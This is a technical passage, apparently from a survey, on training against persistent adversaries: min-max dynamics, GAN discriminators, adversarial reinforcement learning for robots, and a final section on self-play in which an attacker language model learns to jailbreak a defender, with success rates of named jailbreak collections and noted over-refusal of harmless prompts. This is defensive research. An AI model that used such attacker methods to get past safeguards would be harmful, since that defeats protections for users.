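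Heusel and colleagues call the limit of two-timescale training a local Nash equilibrium, but it is not always one. The payoff −θ² + 5θω − ω² satisfies the equilibrium conditions in Borkar's theorem, yet its limit, (0, 0), is not a local Nash equilibrium. A fast adversary leads instead to a local minimax point.

### When the payoff is not concave

"Local" becomes a serious restriction when the adversary's problem has several peaks. Another payoff from Jin and colleagues shows why:

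$$L(\theta,\omega)=0.2\,\theta\omega-\cos\omega$$

Let ω lie between −5 and 5. At θ = 0 the adversary has two best responses, ω = π and ω = −π. The best response is near π if θ is slightly positive and near −π if it is slightly negative, so it jumps at zero. The worst-case loss φ has a kink at θ = 0, where it reaches its minimum of 1, but neither (0, π) nor (0, −π) is a stationary point of the payoff. Jin and colleagues use this example to show that a global solution of the min-max problem need not be a local minimax point.

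When the learner faces exact best responses, θ stays within about one step of zero. If the adversary instead carries ω over and is very fast, starting near ω = π, it stays on that peak, so the learner's gradient, 0.2ω, stays positive and θ keeps falling. The other peak is higher once θ passes zero, but gradient ascent does not cross the valley between them.

The first peak disappears only at θ = −5, where it has moved to ω = π/2. The adversary then moves to the other peak, where ω is strongly negative, and θ starts to increase. The reverse happens at θ = 5, so θ goes back and forth between about −5 and 5 forever, and the worst-case loss swings between 1 and about 4.7.

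On each crossing, the loss the learner trains on falls steadily from about 4.7 to −1.6, then jumps back up when the adversary changes peaks. A plot would look like successful training interrupted by sudden failures. Raising τ makes the adversary follow its current peak more accurately but does not stop the cycle.

*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that a broad class of algorithms can also converge to sets that contain no stationary point of the problem. Its examples include simple two-dimensional problems that are almost of the form θω.

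### Several adversary steps per learner step

The adversary can also take more steps instead of longer ones. Jin and colleagues note that when steps are small, a step-size ratio of τ is essentially equivalent to τ ascent steps for every descent step. In the payoff θω − ω²/4, an ascent step of size 1 halves the distance to the best response, so five steps leave about 3% of the original distance.

The two approaches also use similar amounts of compute. If one backward pass supplies both gradients, as in free adversarial training, a two-timescale method can take K short learner steps in K passes. Taking K ascent steps and then one full-length learner step moves the learner about the same distance in K + 1 passes.

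Inner loops have stronger theoretical guarantees. Ha credits Nouiehed and colleagues with showing in 2019 that several ascent steps per descent step suffice under the PŁ condition, and that the updates amount to inexact descent on φ. For payoffs that are merely concave, Lin and colleagues report that the best methods with inner loops need on the order of 1/ε³ gradient computations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁶ for their own simpler method.

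Concavity isn't needed if the inner loop gets within e of the true maximum every time. Jin and colleagues show that the average squared gradient of a smoothed φ then falls in proportion to 1/√T over T learner steps, down to a floor of 4ℓe. Finding the maximum is the hard part, and extra steps from the old ω may not help. On the cosine payoff, a hundred ascent steps from the previous ω would climb the same peak, and the cycle would continue.

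Restarting the search does help there. At θ = 0.5, an ascent from a random ω between −5 and 5 reaches the higher peak 51% of the time, so the learner's average gradient is only about 0.03, compared with 0.65 for an exact best response. If the search keeps the best result from five random starts, it misses the higher peak only about 3% of the time, and the average gradient rises to 0.61.

A restarted search can also keep Fiez and colleagues' guarantee of steady progress, which does not depend on finding the highest peak. Carrying ω over loses that guarantee, but each update takes less compute. Making the adversary faster restores the guarantee only where its current peak is also its highest.

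## Do GANs minimise the loss that an optimal discriminator defines?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known learners that train against an adversary whose parameters carry over from step to step. GAN theory often assumes that the adversary is optimal at every step. The learner would then be lowering a fixed measure of how far its output is from the real data. Researchers disagree about whether GANs do this in practice.

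### The optimal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator network turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator network D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The generator is the learner, with parameters θ, and the discriminator is the adversary, with parameters ω. Their payoff is

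$$L(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where p is the distribution of the real data and q is the generator's distribution, which depends on θ. The discriminator raises L by rating real samples high and generated ones low. The generator lowers L by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real.

If the discriminator can be any function, one can find its best output separately for each x. The payoff at x is p log D + q log(1 − D), whose slope in D is p/D − q/(1 − D). This is zero at

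$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Putting D* back into the payoff gives the worst-case loss

$$\varphi(\theta)=\mathbb E_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{p+q}\Big]+\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\log\frac{q}{p+q}\Big]=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

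The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The −log 4 appears because p + q = 2m, so each of the two averages contains a −log 2. The JSD is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.693.

Suppose the only possible samples are A and B. Each makes up half of the real data, while the generator produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5/1.2 = 0.417 for A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B. The payoff is then −1.344, which is 0.042 above −log 4. The JSD is half that difference, or 0.021 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

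With these outputs held fixed, moving probability from B to A raises the payoff at a rate of log(1 − 0.417) − log(1 − 0.625) = 0.44. By Danskin's theorem, this is also the slope of φ. A small descent step therefore makes A less common and lowers the divergence.

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the same property. For a fixed discriminator, the payoff is linear in q, so φ is convex in q, and its only minimum is at q = p. Small enough updates to q then lead to p. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every update and that training can change q directly. In practice, training changes the generator's parameters θ, and φ need not be convex in θ.

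According to *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018), the link to the Jensen–Shannon divergence led many researchers to interpret GAN training as approximately minimising that divergence. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), an introductory text, still teaches this interpretation, but only for the idealised case of an optimal discriminator.

### Training against an old discriminator

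Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step, because this would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. Their algorithm takes k discriminator steps for every generator step, and their experiments used k = 1. They expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. Two-timescale training is based on the same idea.

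If the discriminator is out of date, the generator's update can have the wrong sign. Suppose the generator now produces A 70% of the time, but the discriminator is still optimal for an earlier generator that produced A 30% of the time. Its outputs are 0.625 for A and 0.417 for B, so the slope is −0.44 instead of 0.44. A descent step that moves the generator from 70% to 72% lowers the payoff against this discriminator but raises the JSD from 0.021 to 0.026.

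Training a generator for too long against a fixed discriminator can increase the JSD, even if the discriminator was optimal at the start. The discriminator for the 70–30 split rates B higher, so the best generator against it would produce only B, raising the JSD to 0.216, ten times its original value. In larger GANs, this narrowing of the output is called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too much without updating the discriminator can map many noise inputs to the same output.

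### The non-saturating loss

Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated samples, so D is near 0 and the generator's loss log(1 − D) is nearly flat. Let s be the discriminator's score before a sigmoid converts it into a probability. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, which is −0.001 when D = 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator minimise −log D instead. The slope of this non-saturating loss is −(1 − D), which is −0.999 when D = 0.001.

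The players now have different losses, so Danskin's theorem doesn't cover the generator's update. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what the update does when the discriminator is optimal and both distributions have densities. The generator's gradient is then the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

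Although they thought the minus sign looked like a fault because it pushes the distributions apart, the terms add up to 2KL(m‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. This is because KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖m) is the average of log(m/p) under q, and −KL(p‖m) is its average under p.

In the two-sample example, the slope of 2KL(m‖p) is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, close to the 0.44 from the original loss. So the non-saturating loss also gives descent on a fixed function of θ, though not the JSD, as long as the discriminator is optimal. This is an exception to the usual problem with mismatched losses.

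### When a better discriminator gives a worse signal

The JSD is of little use as a training loss where it is flat. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example. The real data lie on a vertical line segment at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces points on a parallel segment at position θ. Unless θ is 0, a discriminator can separate the segments perfectly, so the JSD is log 2. Because it is the same at θ = 10 as at θ = 0.001, the generator can't use its slope to tell which way to move.

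Arjovsky and Bottou argue that image GANs face a similar problem. A generator usually has fewer noise inputs than an image has pixels, so its outputs lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. There is good evidence that real images also lie close to such a surface. Two such surfaces generally overlap in only a negligible part of each, if at all. The JSD is then log 2 however close the surfaces are, and there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere on both.

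They also prove that the generator's gradient under the original loss vanishes as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. If the actual discriminator and its gradient together differ from the perfect ones by less than ε, the generator's gradient has norm less than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's outputs respond to θ.

To test this, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked very good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator iterations.

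With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead and became noisier, and updates with this gradient made the images noticeably worse. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that these updates have infinite variance, but only by assuming that the errors in the discriminator's output and in its gradient are independent. They concede that this assumption is too strong, so the measured gradients are better evidence of instability than the theorem.

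*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) lists two drawbacks of treating the discriminator as already optimal: the gradient collapses, and training the discriminator fully takes a lot of computation. Training the discriminator for longer, the usual remedy for an inaccurate adversary, brings the gradient closer to that of a function with no useful slope.

### The Wasserstein critic

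Arjovsky and colleagues kept the idea of minimising a distance but chose a different one. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For the parallel segments it is |θ|, which has a usable slope everywhere except at the solution. It can also be written as a maximum over functions:

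$$W(p,q)=\max_{f}\;\mathbb E_{p}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{q}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over functions f whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A network called the critic serves as f and outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability.

On the parallel segments, suppose the critic gives a point at horizontal position u the score −ωu. The payoff is then θω. If ω is limited to between −1 and 1, this is the toy payoff, and its worst-case loss, |θ|, is the Wasserstein distance.

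Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the generator's gradient at an optimal critic is the gradient of the Wasserstein distance, wherever both exist. Under mild conditions on the generator, this distance is continuous in the generator's parameters θ and differentiable almost everywhere. They conclude that the critic can and should be trained to optimality, since a better critic gives a more reliable gradient. When they trained a GAN discriminator and a Wasserstein critic to separate two Gaussians, the discriminator saturated, while the critic gave clean gradients everywhere.

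Arjovsky and colleagues' algorithm takes five critic steps for every generator step, and after each critic step it clips the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01. Clipping limits how steep the critic can be, though not to exactly 1, so the payoff estimates the distance only up to an unknown scale and only as well as the network allows. They call clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit, but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

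Changing the distance gives the worst-case loss a useful slope, but the generator may not follow that slope. The critic starts each round from its previous weights, so five steps may leave it far from optimal. In the toy payoff with θ = 0.5 and a stale ω of −0.8, five ascent steps of size 0.1 raise ω only to −0.55, and reaching the best response of 1 would take 36 steps. The real algorithm rescales its steps, so these numbers are only illustrative.

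*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) takes the objection further by attributing the success of Wasserstein GANs to this failure. If this is right, their success is not evidence that they minimise the Wasserstein distance. The paper also notes that, in practice, training does not find the best possible discriminator after each generator update.

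### Learning where the divergence has no slope

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argue that GAN training need not lower a divergence at each step. They accept that the JSD describes the equilibrium, where the generator matches the data, but argue that most routes to it do not lower the JSD at every step.

They tested this with an experiment based on the parallel-lines example. The data followed a Gaussian distribution along a random line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator produced points on its own line. The discriminator was a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Training used the non-saturating loss and ran for 200,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates for each. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the generator started on a line parallel to the data and moved onto the data's line, even though the JSD's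 gradient was zero.

The demonstration was a single run. Fedus and colleagues rightly say that one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable. In higher dimensions, the non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse than the other methods and was the most sensitive to its settings.

They attribute part of the success to the non-saturating loss, because −log D turns small differences in the discriminator's output into strong gradients. For example, suppose the real data are Gaussian with mean 0, the generated data are Gaussian with mean 10, and both have standard deviation 1. With an optimal discriminator, the gradient with respect to the generator's mean is about 0.0000045 under the original loss and about 10 under the non-saturating one.

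This Gaussian example doesn't refute the fixed-loss view, because with an optimal discriminator the non-saturating update is descent on 2KL(m‖p). The parallel lines are harder for that view to explain, because the JSD is constant and 2KL(m‖p) is infinite, so neither has a usable gradient. A discriminator that separates the lines can also keep increasing its objective by making its scores more extreme, as in the Dirac-GAN. The useful gradient must therefore come from a discriminator that has not finished training.

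Fedus and colleagues also found that non-saturating GANs did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. Arjovsky and Bottou had similarly found that further discriminator training made the generator's updates worse. Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that GANs needed a better distance to minimise, whereas Fedus and colleagues concluded that the distance was a poor guide to how GANs learn.

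### Is it the distance or the penalty?

WGAN-GP, a later version of the Wasserstein GAN, replaces weight clipping with a gradient penalty. The penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at points between real and generated samples, where an optimal Wasserstein critic has a slope of 1. If the penalty helps because it makes the estimate of the Wasserstein distance more accurate, there is no obvious reason for it to help a GAN that does not use that distance.

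Fedus and colleagues added the WGAN-GP penalty to the non-saturating GAN anyway. They also tried the penalty from DRAGAN, another GAN variant, which applies its penalty near the real data. On the synthetic lines, both penalties stabilised training and improved convergence, in results averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. The WGAN-GP penalty also made the GAN more robust to 100 discriminator updates, though more updates did not always improve the fit.

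They trained each model on real images from a coloured version of MNIST, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CIFAR-10, using 27 combinations of learning rates and noise sizes. Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to these settings and tended to improve its best results. With one discriminator update per generator update, the penalised GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP did with five.

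This is good evidence that the penalty's benefit does not depend on the Wasserstein distance, but weaker evidence that training has no fixed objective. The penalty discourages the discriminator from making its scores steeper, so its optimum may vary smoothly with the distance between the lines and define a different function that does have a slope. Fedus and colleagues did not test whether training lowers such a function.

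One of their results fits the divergence view better. When they cut WGAN-GP from five critic updates to one, sample quality fell on all three data sets, as one would expect if a Wasserstein critic gives a better gradient when closer to its optimum.

### Bringing the discriminator closer to its optimum

Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, keep the divergence as the goal and try to bring training closer to the theory, which assumes an optimal adversary. They say this assumption is essentially never true in practice. They prove that when it holds, the partial gradient equals the gradient of φ for GANs in general, provided the relevant derivatives exist.

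Their method, AdvAs, adds a penalty to the generator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)\|^2$$

Hamm and Mehra gave the classifier a penalty of the same form, and Munk and colleagues credit earlier research with introducing it in GANs. In a GAN, the penalty steers the generator towards parameters for which the current discriminator is already close to a stationary point, and leaves the discriminator's update unchanged. When the discriminator is optimal and its weights are not on the boundary of the allowed set, the penalty's gradient is zero, so it does not change what the generator minimises.

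Unrolled GANs, which Metz and colleagues introduced in 2016, have a similar effect. The generator looks ahead to the payoff after several discriminator steps and differentiates through those steps. With one step of size s, this payoff is approximately

$$L\big(\theta,\omega+s\nabla_\omega L\big)\approx L(\theta,\omega)+s\,\|\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\omega)\|^2,$$

which has the same extra term as AdvAs. On the toy payoff θω, looking K steps ahead changes the generator's gradient from ω to ω + 2Ksθ. At θ = 0.5 and ω = −0.8, with s = 0.1, the gradient is −0.8 without looking ahead, −0.3 with five steps and +0.2 with ten. Ten steps are enough to give the update the right sign. But the gradient still depends on the stored ω, so the generator's objective is still not a function of θ alone.

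Munk and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a pretrained network computes from real and generated images. Lower values are better.

| Data and model | Discriminator updates with AdvAs | Updates in the comparison | FID with AdvAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small WGAN-GP | 1 | 5 | 28% lower |
| CIFAR-10, AutoGAN | 2 | 5 | 14.5, against 15.0 |
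| CelebA, StyleGAN2 | 1 | 1 | 7.5% lower |

The CIFAR-10 difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Munk and colleagues suggest that AutoGAN's architecture was already tuned for five updates, which may have kept its discriminator close enough to the optimum. On CelebA, each iteration took longer with AdvAs, but its results overtook the baseline's after a day of training. Munk and colleagues saw no significant effect on quality in preliminary tests on two other GANs, BEGAN and LSGAN.

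These gains are consistent with the divergence view but don't establish it, because the same penalty also damps cycling, as it did on the toy payoff. Earlier researchers had proposed it to help the two-player game converge. Munk and colleagues say they cannot quantify how far the generator's gradient is from the gradient of φ when the discriminator is not optimal, so their results don't show whether the gains come from a more accurate gradient or from steadier dynamics.

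## What happens when the adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent?

A GAN's discriminator can compute the gradient of its payoff on every batch. This is harder for an adversary that pushes a walking robot, because it acts many times before the robot falls and its payoff depends on a physics simulator that may not supply gradients. An adversary that writes prompts for a language model chooses among discrete words, so it can't change a word slightly in the way PGD changes a pixel. It can search over text instead, but *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier search methods as prohibitively slow, sometimes taking hours per attack. In such settings, researchers usually train the adversary by reinforcement learning.

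### A frozen learner is part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward until the episode ends. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. The learner's loss is the negative of its return.

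Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, study an adversary that falsifies what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a nearby state ŝ, and the agent acts as if it were there. If the agent's policy π is frozen, the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the false observations, its reward is minus the agent's, and the state changes from s to s′ with probability

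$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. This is a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Under mild conditions it has an optimal policy, and that policy is the adversary's best response. The worst-case loss φ(θ) is therefore as well defined here as it is for images. Where Danskin's theorem applies, the learner can hold the best response fixed and estimate the gradient of φ from sampled episodes.

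A best response has to account for the agent's later rewards as well as its immediate one. Suppose one false observation leads the agent to an action that earns 1 now and 10 later, and another leads it to an action that earns 2 now and nothing later. An attack that minimises the immediate reward picks the first and leaves the agent with a total of 11, while the best response picks the second and leaves it with 2.

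Earlier attacks often followed the gradients of a critic, a network that estimates future returns. Zhang and colleagues found these attacks fairly weak. On a simulated robot called Ant, a critic-based attack lowered the average return from 5,687 to 4,934. A learned adversary with the same perturbation limit lowered it to −872 and made the robot move backwards.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. Approximating one best response takes a whole training run, and the result depends on that run's settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore used hundreds of separate adversaries to test each finished agent. Repeating this after every learner update is infeasible, so the methods below keep the adversary's network and improve it a little at a time.

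### Pushing a robot off balance

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted to train policies that still work when the real world differs from the simulator. They treated a modelling error, such as the wrong friction, as an extra force. An adversary therefore applies forces to chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and its reward is the negative of the robot's.

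Training alternates between two phases. The robot's policy learns for a number of iterations while the adversary is frozen, then the adversary learns while the robot's policy is frozen. Both networks carry over from one phase to the next. Pinto and colleagues rejected a permanently fixed adversary because the robot could overfit to it.

They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. With no disturbance at test time, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training on all four of the harder tasks. The gap was smaller between the best single policies. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but slightly lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the mass or friction changed.

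In the most informative test of worst-case loss, each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it. Policies from adversarial training also performed better in this test. This partly answers the worry that the learner had adapted only to the adversary it trained against, although the new adversaries were of the same type as the old ones.

Pinto and colleagues aim for an equilibrium of the game, but alternating updates of two networks need not reach one. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), the equilibrium is typically hard to find because the problem is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, an adversary that acts at random, which leaves the learner with an ordinary maximisation problem but makes it less robust. Random disturbances give training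 a fixed objective in the working sense, since their distribution does not depend on what the learner does.

### Training against false observations

Zhang and colleagues use the same alternation for their observation attacks. In their experiments, they update the agent's policy once, then the adversary once, and keep both networks for the next round. This is very far from training a fresh best response, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the two optimisations still need twice the usual number of training steps.

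The agent's problem is harder than the adversary's. The adversary sees the true state when it trains against a frozen agent, but the agent sees only false observations, even when the adversary is frozen. Past observations can help the agent work out its true state, so Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with a memory, using a recurrent network.

The table gives the average return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, including newly trained adversaries. Each method's result is for the agent with median robustness among the 21 trained with that method.

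| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Critic-based adversary | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Learned adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary, policy with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

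Training against the weak critic-based attack left two of the four robots less robust than training with no adversary, whereas the learned adversary helped on every task. The paper claims that the learned adversary without memory beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but the penalty has the higher average in these results on all four tasks. Some of the spreads are also very wide, such as 2,170 ± 2,097 on HalfCheetah.

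The penalty has its own adversary, which searches at each state for the nearby observation that most changes the policy's action, much as TRADES does for images. It starts a new search each time. The best results came from combining this adversary, which considers one state at a time, with a persistent one that plans over the whole episode.

### Several adversaries instead of one

A policy can do well against the adversary it trained with and badly against another from the same class. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) showed this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Each adversary could add a limited action to the robot's. On the Hopper-type tasks, policies that earned high returns against their own adversary performed very poorly against adversaries from other runs.

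The paper's example is a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind then topples it. The remedy is to train a population of adversaries from different random starting weights and pick one at random for each episode. After a batch of episodes, every network updates, with each adversary using only the episodes it took part in, and all the networks carry over to the next batch. Policies trained against three adversaries remained robust when the adversaries were swapped.

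Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the policies on robots with altered friction, which none of the adversaries could reproduce exactly. The last row of the table shows domain randomisation, in which friction and mass vary at random within ranges the researchers choose in advance. The figures are average returns over ten seeds.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
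| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper but hardly any on Ant. The adversaries share a fixed number of simulated steps, so each one learns less as the population grows. On Hopper, the test return rose with up to three adversaries and then generally declined as more were added.

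Of the methods in the table, domain randomisation most clearly has a fixed objective, which is the average loss over a distribution chosen before training. It did best on Hopper and Ant but worst on HalfCheetah, where the policy became good at low friction at the expense of performance elsewhere. Such a tradeoff can reduce the average loss even when the worst-case loss increases.

### What a population changes

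Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical account of why populations of adversaries help. Their objective averages over the adversaries, so if every adversary gave an exact best response, the average would be φ(θ), the same as for a single adversary, and the extra adversaries would add nothing. The benefit must therefore come from adversaries that are imperfect in different ways.

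The earlier payoff 0.2θω − cos ω shows how this can work. A single fast adversary stayed too long on one of the two peaks and kept θ swinging. Suppose instead that each peak has one adversary and the learner trains on the average of their payoffs. For small θ, the peaks are at ω = π + 0.2θ and ω = −π + 0.2θ, so the average ω is 0.2θ and the learner's gradient is 0.04θ. Descent then takes θ to zero, the minimum of φ.

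The result depends on the adversaries splitting evenly between the two peaks. With three adversaries, two near π and one near −π, the learner settles at about θ = −4.3, where the worst-case loss is 4.1 instead of 1. This happens because the learner minimises an average over the adversaries, so the peak with two of them counts double. On the payoff θω, a population does not help. Every adversary has the same gradient, so their average moves exactly as a single adversary would, and the cycle remains.

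### Language models that attack and defend

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. The usual remedy is to collect jailbreaks, retrain the model to resist them, then look for new ones. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead trained an attacking language model together with the defending one.

Liu and colleagues start each game from a harmful or harmless seed request. The attacker rewrites it while trying to keep its intent, the defender answers, and a third model judges the result. The defender earns reward for a harmless answer, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward. The attacker also earns reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both players earn reward for correct formatting, so the game is mostly but not entirely zero-sum.

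One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. At every training step, it plays a batch of games against itself, and then a single update of the shared weights combines the gradients from both roles.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two models with separate weights and update both after each batch. They argue that a model able to write attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also reject a zero-sum reward, under which an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their game, the attacker does well if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Their judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, because they consider comparisons more reliable.

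When the learner and adversary share weights, their updates can cancel, as they would in the toy payoff θω if θ and ω had to be the same number. A language model can avoid most of this cancellation because its instructions specify which role to play. The update depends only on the shared weights, but that does not make it descent on a function of those weights. If we treat the pair (θ, ω) in the toy payoff as a single set of weights, it still circles as before.

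### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if their zero-sum game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. The proof assumes that refusing always earns zero. At equilibrium the defender's average reward is at least zero, or it would do better by refusing everything. If any prompt gave it a negative reward, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist.

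This result concerns φ, because an equilibrium defender has the best possible worst case. But the proof doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, and it assumes different rewards from those used in practice. It also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt, while a real attacker tends to send the kinds of prompt that its training has made likely.

### Does it help to keep training the attacker?

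Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the same defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions in the table also included supervised training to preserve conversational ability. The figures are the success rates of fixed collections of adversarial prompts against the open language model Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
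| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% |

Self-play did better on three collections and made no difference on DAN. The defender that faced fixed attacks quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness during training, so its training loss was a poor guide to its robustness. The same was true in Hamm and Mehra's experiment with frozen images.

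An attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, with a single tactic accounting for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender that learns to block a tactic removes the attacker's reward for repeating it.

Automated attacks that adapt to the finished model are a harder test. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play lowered the success rate of one such attack, PAIR, from 21.8% to 10.8%, and of another, AutoDAN, from 17.0% to 10.5%. Training had used only single-turn attacks, and X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The defender improved against attacks it had not trained on, but it is still far from the safety that the equilibrium theorem describes.

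Paulus and colleagues also froze their attacker after training it only to write in the correct format. The table gives success rates against Qwen2.5-7B for this change to their method and two others.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
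| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The "averaging" in the last row is a moving average of each model's past weights, which smooths out recent changes. The full method uses the averaged models to generate the attacks and answers for training. Without averaging, the defender was much less robust.

A trained attacker helped, especially on WildJailbreak, but most of the improvement over the original model remained without one. The judge and the averaging mattered more. Paulus and colleagues conclude that actively training the attacker is important. That seems right for the harder prompts, but it overstates how much of the total gain came from training the attacker.

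Paulus and colleagues also attacked their defender with methods that adapt to it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% on the original model and 37.2% on a model trained by Liu and colleagues. An attack that uses the model's gradients and can produce unreadable text succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more than the 23.4% on Liu and colleagues' model. Paulus and colleagues had designed their defence for readable attacks.

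This comparison does not settle whether the players should share weights, because the two methods also differ in their rewards, judges and training algorithms. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 22.3% of the time against a model trained with a version of the newer method that had separate weights and the same swapped rewards, but a judge that gives scalar scores. They succeeded 41.1% of the time against Liu and colleagues' model and 8.5% of the time against the model trained with the full method. The safety gains can also come with more refusals of harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, the full method reduced compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%.

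Later systems vary the same structure. *MAGIC* (2026) uses two separate models and freezes each in turn, as Pinto and colleagues did with robots. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both players in stages with more detailed rewards. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the game to agents that use tools over many turns, so its attacker must generate whole tasks that are both valid and adversarial.

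### Does the defender's target depend on the attacker?

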